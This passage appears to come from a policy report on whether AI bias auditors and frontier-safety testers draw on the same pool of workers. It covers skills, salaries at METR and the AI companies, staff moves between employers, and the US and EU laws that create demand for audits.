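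In a made-up example, the model gives the same answer to both versions of 440 CVs. It chooses only the version with a man's name for 40, and only the version with a woman's name for 20. The auditor can focus on the 60 CVs where the answers differed. If the name made no difference, the auditor would expect about 30 to go each way, with a standard deviation of √(60 × ½ × ½), or about 3.9. Forty is about 2.6 standard deviations above 30, and chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in a hundred.

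To trust this result, the auditor would have to record the model's version and settings, try other wordings of the request, and read some answers to check that the model had understood the task. Safety testers do the same. An auditor who had run many such tests would still need to learn how to build a hacking task, but would already know how to run an experiment on a model.

Social scientists could also move between the fields. The UK institute's Societal Impacts team uses methods from computational social science, and two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed had backgrounds in quantitative or computational social science. The team studies different topics from a bias audit, but an experiment on whether a chatbot manipulates its users and a good study of hiring both need a suitable sample, a comparison group and careful treatment of missing data.

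The third area of overlap is the review of controls. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on Harver's hiring software, has about seven pages of findings on unequal outcomes and another three on governance and risk assessment. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, explains in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (2026) that the company works under ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance. Auditors can use this standard to examine many kinds of claim, so experience with it carries over to reviewing an AI developer's safety procedures.

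### One pool of workers or two?

The argument for a single pool is that both fields want people who can design an experiment, write the code and explain the result to a company's lawyers, and neither field requires a licence. As employers start to use general-purpose models in hiring, bias auditors will also need to test the kind of system that frontier-safety testers already study. The two fields also share some ideas. Brundage and colleagues draw on earlier research into algorithmic auditing, including proposals to model audits on financial assurance.

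The argument for two pools is that the essential skills differ from one employer to another. DCI needs people who can validate a hiring test and defend their analysis in court. METR needs engineers who can keep thousands of tests running, and the UK institute needs people who understand biological models. Retraining most of these specialists for one another's jobs would take years. Their professional circles also look fairly separate. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, none of whom lists Holistic AI, DCI, BABL AI, ORCAA or Eticas as an affiliation.

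The evidence suggests that the core testing jobs draw on two separate pools of people. Industrial psychologists and employment lawyers, who work on fairness audits, have few reasons to apply for the same posts as the security researchers, biologists and infrastructure engineers who test frontier models. Data scientists, quantitative social scientists, people who review company controls and many junior researchers could work in either field. A new law would therefore be more likely to cause competition for staff if it required reviews of company controls or tests of language models than if it required only impact ratios calculated from past hiring records.

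The backgrounds listed in Groves and colleagues' study allow a very rough estimate of the share of bias auditors who could also run frontier-safety tests. Of the 11 people who provided bias audits, one had a background in software engineering and five in data science. The share would be 9% if only the software engineer could run those tests, and 55% if all six could. Even this wide range is uncertain, because the sample is small and a two-word description of someone's background doesn't show how well they can code.

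No comparable list exists for movement in the other direction. An engineer who can build a hacking test could quickly learn to calculate impact ratios, and New York's rule would require no further qualification. Those skills would be enough for a basic audit from complete records, but not for an employer who expects a discrimination lawsuit and wants an expert witness.

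## How strongly does pay draw evaluators to AI companies?

AI companies probably attract frontier-safety testers more with shares than with salaries, because METR now offers salaries close to theirs. Nobody appears to have counted how many testers take company jobs, but the best-known moves of 2026 were from Anthropic and Google DeepMind to METR. Pay probably draws fewer bias auditors, because AI companies have fewer jobs for people with their skills, and several large technology firms have closed or broken up teams that used to hire them.

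### Salaries at METR, OpenAI and the government institutes

In June 2026, METR listed a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for a member of its technical staff, and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. A late-August job-board copy of its advertisement for a cyberforensics role, which involves investigating attacks by AI agents, gives a range of $402,048 to $578,583. METR's advertisement for a chief information security officer gives the same range.

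| Employer | Post | Date | Advertised annual pay | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Member of technical staff | June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | No |
| METR | Cloud infrastructure engineer | June 2026 | $285,548–$428,581 | No |
| METR | Cyberforensics researcher | August 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 | No |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | December 2025 | $555,000 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical staff, junior to senior | 2025 | £65,000–£145,000 | No |

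METR's pay has risen quickly. It offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000 in 2024 and senior researchers $257,795 to $450,885 in November 2025, though those posts differ too much for an exact comparison. METR also raised the pay range in one advertisement while it was still open. The advertisement, for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000 in mid-March 2026, and by June METR had raised the bottom of that range by 14% and the top by 12%. It might have done this because it was losing candidates to better offers, or because it wanted more experienced ones.

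METR has also changed which employers it compares its pay with. In a general listing first posted in January 2023, it described its pay, excluding equity, as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area. On its careers page, it now promises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs". METR's president, Chris Painter, similarly told Business Insider that its pay was close to the companies' but came without stock, according to 金融界. Both statements come from an employer trying to recruit.

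OpenAI's head of preparedness, listed in the table, leads the company's work on catastrophic risks. The advertised salary of $555,000 is near the top of METR's range for its security chief. The comparison is rough because the two jobs are similar in seniority but differ widely in scope. On salary alone, METR can compete for at least some senior people, but OpenAI's offer also included shares.

The government institutes pay far less. The top salary in the British institute's 2025 advertisements was well below the bottom of METR's range at any recent exchange rate. London salaries are generally lower than those in the Bay Area, and the institute also offers a civil-service pension, so the table overstates the gap for someone who wants to stay in Britain. In the United States, the ordinary federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025. An engineer earning that much would gain about $90,000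 a year by moving to METR at its lowest salary. The institutes may therefore lose people to METR as well as to AI companies.

### What shares add

AI companies usually grant employees shares that vest, or become their property, in stages. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns about AI safety, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation.

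A made-up example shows how much shares can matter when salaries are nearly equal. Suppose an AI company pays a researcher a salary of $400,000 and has granted shares worth $1.2 million, which vest evenly over four years. The researcher earns $700,000 a year, including $300,000 in shares. If METR offers a salary of $450,000, the move raises the researcher's salary by $50,000 but reduces total pay by $250,000 a year.

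The gap also depends on the share price. The researcher gives up $550,000 a year by moving if the shares double in value, and $100,000 if they halve. METR can't offer a similar chance of gain because, as a nonprofit, it has no shares to give.

If METR matched such offers by paying one newcomer an additional $250,000 a year, its existing researchers would reasonably ask for the same. Raises for the 25 technical staff on its November page would come to $6.25 million a year. METR doesn't accept donations from frontier AI companies or their employees, according to 金融界, though it accepts computing power from the companies. Refusing these donations protects its independence but rules out some wealthy people who understand its work and might pay for higher salaries.

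Anthropic's recent stock-market flotation, mentioned in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), could draw people to the company or make it easier for them to leave. It makes new share grants easier to value and eventually to sell, which should help the company recruit. But it also lets long-serving employees turn vested shares into cash, and those who are already rich may care less about a pay cut than those with a mortgage and shares about to vest.

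### Why more money may not produce more testers

In August 2026, Beth Barnes complained that METR was short of people, not money. Raising pay may not solve the shortage in the short run, because only a limited number of people can do this work and higher pay at one employer mostly draws them away from another.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people can run difficult tests on frontier models, and that 60 work inside AI companies and 40 outside. If METR raises its salaries and hires five from the companies, 45 will work outside and 55 inside. The public gets more independent testing, which may well be worth having, but there are still only 100 testers. If the companies respond by raising their own pay, the five may go back, and everyone's salary will be higher.

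The companies' safety teams may also be understaffed. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes Barnes as calling those teams, METR and other independent organisations "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. She mentions a lack of time to build tests, to read and answer companies' safety claims, and to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. A researcher who leaves Anthropic's safety team for METR eases METR's shortage but may worsen Anthropic's.

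Higher pay can bring in people from other fields. METR, for example, wants its cyberforensics researchers to have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish. They must understand how developers train and deploy frontier models, but they don't need to have worked on AI agents. METR also welcomes experience in law enforcement, intelligence or transport-accident investigation. If it hires someone from a cybersecurity firm, the number of frontier-safety testers rises by one and the firm has to find a replacement.

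Other skills are harder to find outside AI. Neev Parikh, the METR researcher who complained to Business Insider about the shortage, said it particularly limited work on how models reason internally. Parikh would be happy to see ten times as many people in the field. Few industries outside AI employ people to study the inside of neural networks, so METR would have to train newcomers or hire from universities and AI companies.

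The shortage extends beyond engineers. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the skills that AI auditing needs, said that very few people could answer the technical questions or the related questions about how AI companies govern themselves (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). Irwin also reports that training more people who can may take longer than many supporters of auditing realise.

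METR also can't yet hand the hardest part of the job to AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models tried to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the results. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models are much better at coding, so they may save engineers' time before they can replace the people who decide what to test.

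Painter is more hopeful than Barnes about how quickly the field could grow. He told Business Insider that more employees of AI companies might join METR if the industry had clear rules, and that the field could then expand very quickly. If he is right, part of today's shortage exists because capable people are unwilling to become evaluators. Higher pay could persuade a few of them, but so could more confidence that AI companies would have to act on an evaluator's findings.

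### People who moved

Joe Benton, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in late August 2026 to join METR. Josh Engels, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, also left to join METR. They planned to investigate incidents in which AI systems strayed from human instructions or intentions, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Both called for companies to be more open about such incidents.

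*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives reasons for leaving that are unrelated to pay. Benton argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that the public can't see how close the companies are to losing control of their systems. In Benton's view, an outside organisation could change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at its present speed could be a gain, but doubts that politicians will try while the most advanced work is hidden from them.

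The essay also suggests why others stay. According to Benton, many safety researchers at AI companies want to do what is right for the world but feel trapped, because staying may involve them in enormous harm and less careful people may replace them if they leave. Someone who stays to avoid being replaced by a less careful person would not necessarily leave for a higher salary at METR. Some may also value daily access to unreleased models, which outside testers usually get only briefly.

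Embedding assessors inside AI companies may weaken that second attraction. METR expects its cyberforensics researchers to spend up to several weeks at a time inside a company, probably with one to four colleagues. They would see much more than an outside tester with a few days' access while still working for METR.

Others have also moved from AI companies to outside groups. Rif A. Saurous, formerly of Google, is one of the 11 contributors Kinniment and colleagues list for METR's November evaluation. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, was OpenAI's senior adviser on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He left to found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), according to Scaling Laws' *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (2026). AVERI is a nonprofit that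 designs standards for frontier audits.

Others have moved to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), joined Anthropic in 2025. Her background is in law and policy, so the government lost a leader rather than a tester. Fabien Roger left Redwood Research to do safety research at Anthropic. Neither move shows that money was the reason.

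Counting publicised departures from AI companies would probably overstate how many people move to METR compared with how many leave it. Journalists report on researchers who give up shares and warn the public about AI, but few people usually notice when a tester takes a better-paid job at an AI company.

Even so, a few more departures from AI companies could change METR a great deal. According to 金融界, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. If 1% of them joined METR, its staff of 35 would grow by more than a third. But some signatories may lack the right skills, and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares.

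### Has METR itself taken people from other safety work?

METR could also worsen the shortage by hiring people who were already doing useful safety research. Barnes said in a public online discussion that it had done little of this. She said that only two or three employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety immediately before joining, and that she considered this when hiring because she did not want to pull people away from other good work.

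A critic disagreed and listed 14 people at METR, including Barnes, who had been around the AI safety field for years. Their earlier work included research at OpenAI, doctoral research at Berkeley, fellowships and grantmaking. The critic argued that without METR they would probably be working on another safety project.

Barnes replied that she had meant something narrower. METR had hired one person straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Others had worked in policy, grantmaking or operations. She agreed that her original wording had overstated the point and edited it, but still believed that METR had not greatly reduced the supply of technical safety researchers.

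Barnes counted the jobs people left, while her critic asked what they would have done if METR had not hired them. The critic's comparison is the right one for judging METR's effect, but it is harder to check because it depends on guesses about careers that never happened. A student whom METR hires might otherwise have become a safety researcher elsewhere or gone to work in finance.

They also disagreed about which people are scarce. The critic thought that AI safety needed founders, communicators and generalists more than additional technical researchers, and so also counted METR's policy and operations staff as a loss. Barnes had focused on technical staff because most of METR's jobs are technical, and did not claim that technical staff were vastly more important.

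Barnes listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had several years' experience of technical safety work before they joined, and guessed that she was wrong about roughly two. She listed 21 as coming from the safety teams of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine from universities or nonprofits. By her list, 70% had moved from one AI company to another, which did not directly reduce the number of people working outside AI companies. The list omits people she did not know about.

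Another participant agreed with Barnes that METR had done little harm to the supply, but thought Anthropic had done a great deal. This person thought Google DeepMind had probably done moderate harm, and less than it might have because many researchers prefer to live in London. The original critic accepted that METR had absorbed fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but ranked METR and Apollo next after the companies. Barnes pointed out that the UK institute was much larger than either.

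### Do bias auditors feel the same pull?

Six of the 11 bias auditors in Groves and colleagues' interviews had backgrounds in data science or software engineering, the people most likely to have offers from AI companies. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median data scientist earned $112,590 in May 2024, and the median accountant or auditor earned $81,680. Neither figure measures what bias-audit firms or large consultancies pay for this work. But METR's lowest advertised salary is about two and a half times the data scientist median, so a data scientist on ordinary pay who could pass its tests would have a strong financial reason to apply.

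The income from bias audits limits how much an audit firm can raise pay in response. As an invented example, suppose a firm charges $20,000 for an audit that takes one auditor four weeks. In a 44-week working year, the auditor could complete 11 audits and bring in $220,000. That wouldn't cover METR's lowest salary, even if the firm spent nothing on an office, sales staff or insurance. The firm would have to charge almost $26,000 per audit just to cover the salary.

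At the same hypothetical fee of $20,000, the 33 published reports a year that Gerchick and colleagues' count implies would bring in $660,000 for all the auditors combined. That would pay two people METR's lowest salary and leave about $89,000. Unpublished audits and work under other laws would add income, but employers who only want to satisfy New York's law have little reason to pay for an especially thorough audit.

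Frontier audits cost much more than bias audits. Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for the most limited kind is $300,000 to $600,000, equal to 15 to 30 bias audits at the hypothetical fee. If four people spent three months on such an audit, they would do one year's work between them, and the estimate would cover a year's pay across METR's ordinary salary range, from bottom to top. These larger sums help explain why frontier-safety organisations can pay so much more, though they do not make bias auditors qualified for the work.

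AI companies also offer fewer openings to fairness specialists. Twitter cut most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022. In March 2023 Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

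The cuts may have increased the number of people available for outside audits. Rumman Chowdhury left Parity, the small algorithmic-auditing company she had founded, in 2021 to lead Twitter's ethics team. Twitter cut the team less than two years later, and Chowdhury went on to lead Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI models.

Better-paid advisory work, which two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees described, may be the more immediate temptation for bias auditors who stay in auditing. An industrial psychologist can sell advice or give evidence in discrimination cases without learning to build a test of an AI model's hacking ability. A data scientist in the same firm can also do this work, but has a better chance than the psychologist of getting a job at an AI company or METR.

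## What do audit laws and agreements require, and when?

New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from January 2028. Most other AI laws require companies to assess themselves, publish information or warn people, which they can do without an outside auditor. Six frontier AI companies have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work inside their companies.

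### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* lets an employer or employment agency use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed it twice while writing the detailed rules.

The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so the maximum fines for two weeks would total $20,000. If an audit also cost $20,000 (an invented price), an employer that expected to be caught would have good reason to buy one.

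Few employers published audits in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job applicant might. They randomly sampled 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired recent Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

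Only 18 of the 391 employers, or 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice the law requires for applicants. The share that had posted audits was also 5% among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply, so an audit mandate can also reduce the number of tools that need auditing.

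The 18 posted reports are an imperfect measure of auditors' work. Only 13 were distinct, but the count also leaves out unpublished audits. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A published report of unequal outcomes could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which a lawyer might consider a bigger risk than a fine from the city.

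The risk of a fine has been small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, though several could involve a single company. They also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law.

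The city took the names of the 32 companies from lists published by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It therefore reviewed only employers that had already published an audit.

The city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. This could create some work for auditors, because about half of the 2023 reports had no known successor in 2024, though some employers may have stopped using the tools. But the city cited limited resources and declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so an employer that has never published an audit still faces little risk of enforcement unless somebody complains. Timko and Schmidt,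 writing for DCI, which sells these audits, expect more structured enforcement if the city keeps its promises.

### Other laws on automated decisions

Other laws give employers reasons to test their software but don't require an outside audit. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has barred them from using it to discriminate, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A cautious employer might commission a bias audit to check whether it complies, but it could also use its own staff.

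Colorado's AI Act, which the state passed in 2024 and later postponed, took a similar approach. As passed, it required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to assess the risk of discrimination every year. A company could do the assessment itself or pay someone else to do it.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including hiring software, but these duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, suppliers of hiring software will be able to assess their own compliance. Some other systems, such as AI in medical devices that already need an outside body's approval, will need that approval under the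 Act too. These bodies will check much more than unequal treatment, so their work will only partly resemble a bias audit.

In August 2025, Miller (2025) reported on a California bill that would have required developers of automated-decision tools to obtain third-party audits. Only a handful of companies offered such audits at the time, and business groups objected that the bill was too broad and vague. Such a mandate would probably increase demand for bias auditors far more than the notice and self-assessment laws do.

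### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had laws that make large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois added independent verification (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

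The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. This duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first meets both conditions if that is later. The duty to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company handles catastrophic risks, starts on the same day, so the first auditors will examine rules that have only just become binding in Illinois.

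The auditor mainly reviews controls. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test, published a summary of the results before or at release, and gave a senior person enough power to enforce the framework. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat the test, though an auditor who understood how such tests work could more easily spot a weak one.

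The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes with redactions. To protect its secrets, it may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. These precautions could lengthen each audit and make it harder for one team to work on several at once.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. This wording seems to let an accounting firm lead the audit if it has experience of hiring such experts, although Levi and colleagues describe it as requiring technical expertise of the auditor. That would bring more firms into the market, but they would still need to hire from the small group of people who understand frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a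 financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The Act doesn't require a licence or set a minimum number of auditors.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. These lists could become the first public record of who audits frontier developers.

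A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first fine could exceed the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most limited frontier audit, but a deeper audit may cost as much as the fine or more. The Act largely lets the developer and the auditor, who must follow generally accepted auditing standards, choose how deep the audit goes.

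The Act may also increase demand for testing. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It must also publicly disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, even if they weren't involved at all.

The Illinois Act lets the state accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of compliance with the Act, but only if the federal document requires equivalent third-party audits, so auditors would still be needed. A federal law that overrode the Act could remove that need, and Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

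### The White House Accord and embedded assessors

The White House expects AI companies to have outside auditors a year earlier than Illinois does. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

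Six companies looking for auditors in the same three months could strain a field in which the best-known testing organisations have a few dozen staff each. But the deadline is for hiring auditors, and a company could meet it by signing a contract for work that begins later. A large accounting firm might also be able to do much of the auditing without hiring from METR or Apollo. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may be hired before they know exactly what to check.

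Embedded assessors have created demand for safety testers more directly. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company promised not to veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Six people are about a sixth of the 35 staff METR had in August. METR has hired since then, so the share is probably a little lower now. If all six are technical staff, they make up almost a quarter of the 25 technical staff METR listed in November.

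OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The two companies have five such arrangements between them, and METR is part of two. These agreements will probably put more pressure on existing testers than the same number of control audits would, because the companies chose organisations whose staff already know how to study frontier models. An accountant could hardly replace a METR researcher trying to defeat a company's system for monitoring AI agents.

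### California's rules for auditors

California's new rules for AI auditors do not require anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state considers fit to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, have enough technical experts, and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on what it finds. The law states that no developer has to use an IVO, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s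 Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Virginia lawmakers considered independent verification in HB 797.

Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to seek an assessment. One would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later one would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence, so it is less valuable to developers and they will probably commission fewer.

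From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering. The definition, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs "for compliance with state law". It mentions neither discrimination nor catastrophic risk, so it can include both fairness and frontier safety work. But it covers audits of a company's controls more clearly than it covers testing.

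| Work done after 2028 | Does the auditor have to register? |
|---|---|
| Checking whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that California requires | Yes |
| Checking an employer's AI controls against California's discrimination law | Probably |
| Calculating impact ratios only for New York City's law | Probably not |
| Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, without judging legal compliance | Probably not |

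These answers are inferences from the wording, and the agency can adopt regulations that settle the doubtful cases. The frontier developer's case is the clearest because California law requires the framework. Discrimination law mainly forbids an outcome, so an auditor might argue that no particular control is "necessary" to comply with it. New York's audits probably fall outside the definition. Auditors who register must list the California laws under which they work, so "state law" appears to mean California's. The same reasoning would exclude an audit done only for Illinois.

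To register, auditors pay a fee, describe their methods and list any certifications, but they don't take an exam. The law also bars someone who was responsible for a developer's safety controls from auditing them until 12 months after leaving the developer, so a researcher who moved from Anthropic to METR might have to start by auditing another company.

The restriction in the other direction is weaker. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, but they can accept one after the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months, so the final version makes it easier for AI companies to recruit their auditors.

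More requirements may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

### The dates in order

| Date | Law or agreement | Who is covered | Is an outside audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools | Yes, every year |
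| 1 January 2026 | Illinois Human Rights Act changes | Employers that use AI | No |
| 1 January 2026 | California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | No |
| October 2026 | METR's access to Anthropic | Anthropic | No, the company agreed to it |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's four embedded assessors | OpenAI | No, the company agreed to it |
| 31 December 2026 | White House Accord deadline | Six AI companies | No, but the companies promised to hire auditors |
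| 1 January 2027 | New York State's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties, including hiring | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Not for hiring software |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 audit duty | Large frontier developers | Yes, every year |
| 1 January 2028 | Criteria due under California's SB 813 | Auditors that want IVO status | No |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk duties for AI in products | Makers of regulated products | For some products |
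| 1 January 2029 | California's AB 1405 registration | Auditors of compliance with California law | No, but auditors must register |

The dates for the three states' frontier laws come from DLA Piper (2026). Illinois's law is the next after New York City's to require outside audits for AI in general rather than for particular products. New legal demand is therefore mostly for people who can audit frontier developers, while demand for bias auditors depends largely on how well New York City enforces a law that is more than three years old.

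### How many audits a year?

Nobody publishes an official total of audits for either field, so any estimate needs assumptions. For bias audits, the low estimate is the 33 reports a year that Gerchick and colleagues found in their search. The high estimate multiplies that by ten, an invented figure, to allow for missed reports, unpublished audits and work done for other reasons. For frontier developers, the low estimate assumes one audit a year for each of the six Accord companies. The high estimate assumes that Illinois's law will cover another six companies and that each company will use one audit to satisfy both the law and the Accord.

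| | Bias audits, low | Bias audits, high | Frontier audits, low | Frontier audits, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits a year | 33 | 330 | 6 | 12 |
| Assumed work per audit | One person for four weeks | One person for four weeks | Four people for three months | Eight people for nine months |
| Full-time auditors needed | 3 | 30 | 6 | 72 |

The workloads are invented, and the bias audit figures assume 44 working weeks a year. In both the low and the high case, frontier developers would commission far fewer audits than employers but need at least twice as many auditors. The number of auditors needed depends most on the depth of the audits. Twelve short audits would occupy 12 people, while twelve longer ones would occupy 72.

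Seventy-two people would equal 43% of the roughly 167 technical staff at METR, Apollo, Transluce and the UK's AI Security Institute. They would not all have to be testers, since accountants and others who review company controls could do much of what Illinois requires. But embedded assessors would add to the total. The six METR staff at Anthropic already match the low estimate for all frontier audits combined.

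The number of bias audits would also grow more slowly than the number of employers covered, because employers that pool their data can share one audit of the same tool. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data. If 50 employers rented the same software, they might need only one analysis. *Null Compliance* says each employer must publish a unique report, but the city's explanation of its rules allows employers to share an audit. Demand for auditors therefore depends more on the number of different tools in use than on the number of employers.

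From January 2027, every large frontier developer that operates in Illinois must file a disclosure statement, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. The list should show more accurately how many companies will need an auditor in 2028.

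## Has demand in one field taken auditors from the other?

Demand in one field has probably taken few auditors from the other so far. New York City's hiring law created too little work to draw many auditors away from safety testing, and most of the hiring for the new safety audits has yet to happen. No published survey or hiring data appear to track moves between the two fields, so the best available approach is to estimate how large a loss could be and then look for signs of one.

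### How many people could a new law draw away?

Suppose a frontier-safety law creates *N* new posts. People from outside both fields, such as accountants and security engineers, fill *E* of them, which leaves *N* − *E* posts that bias auditors might take. If there are *F* bias auditors and a share *v* of them could do the work, at most *v* × *F* of them could move. Bias auditing can't lose more people than there are posts left, or more than are able to fill them:

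largest loss = the smaller of (*N* − *E*) and (*v* × *F*)

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Bias auditors (F) | Share able to do the work (v) | New posts (N) | Filled from outside (E) | Posts left | Bias auditors able to move | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 15 (7.5%) |
| 200 | 2% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 4 | 4 (2%) |
| 200 | 10% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 20 (10%) |

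In the top row, 20 bias auditors are qualified for safety work, but only 15 posts are left for them. If only 2% of bias auditors were qualified, at most four could leave, however many posts stayed empty. The number who can leave also depends on how many posts outsiders fill. In the bottom row, outsiders fill only ten, so all 20 qualified bias auditors could leave.

With 15 posts left, the largest possible loss is 15 auditors if at least 7.5% of bias auditors have the skills. The interviews with New York auditors gave a very rough range of 9% to 55% for this share, which is entirely above 7.5%.

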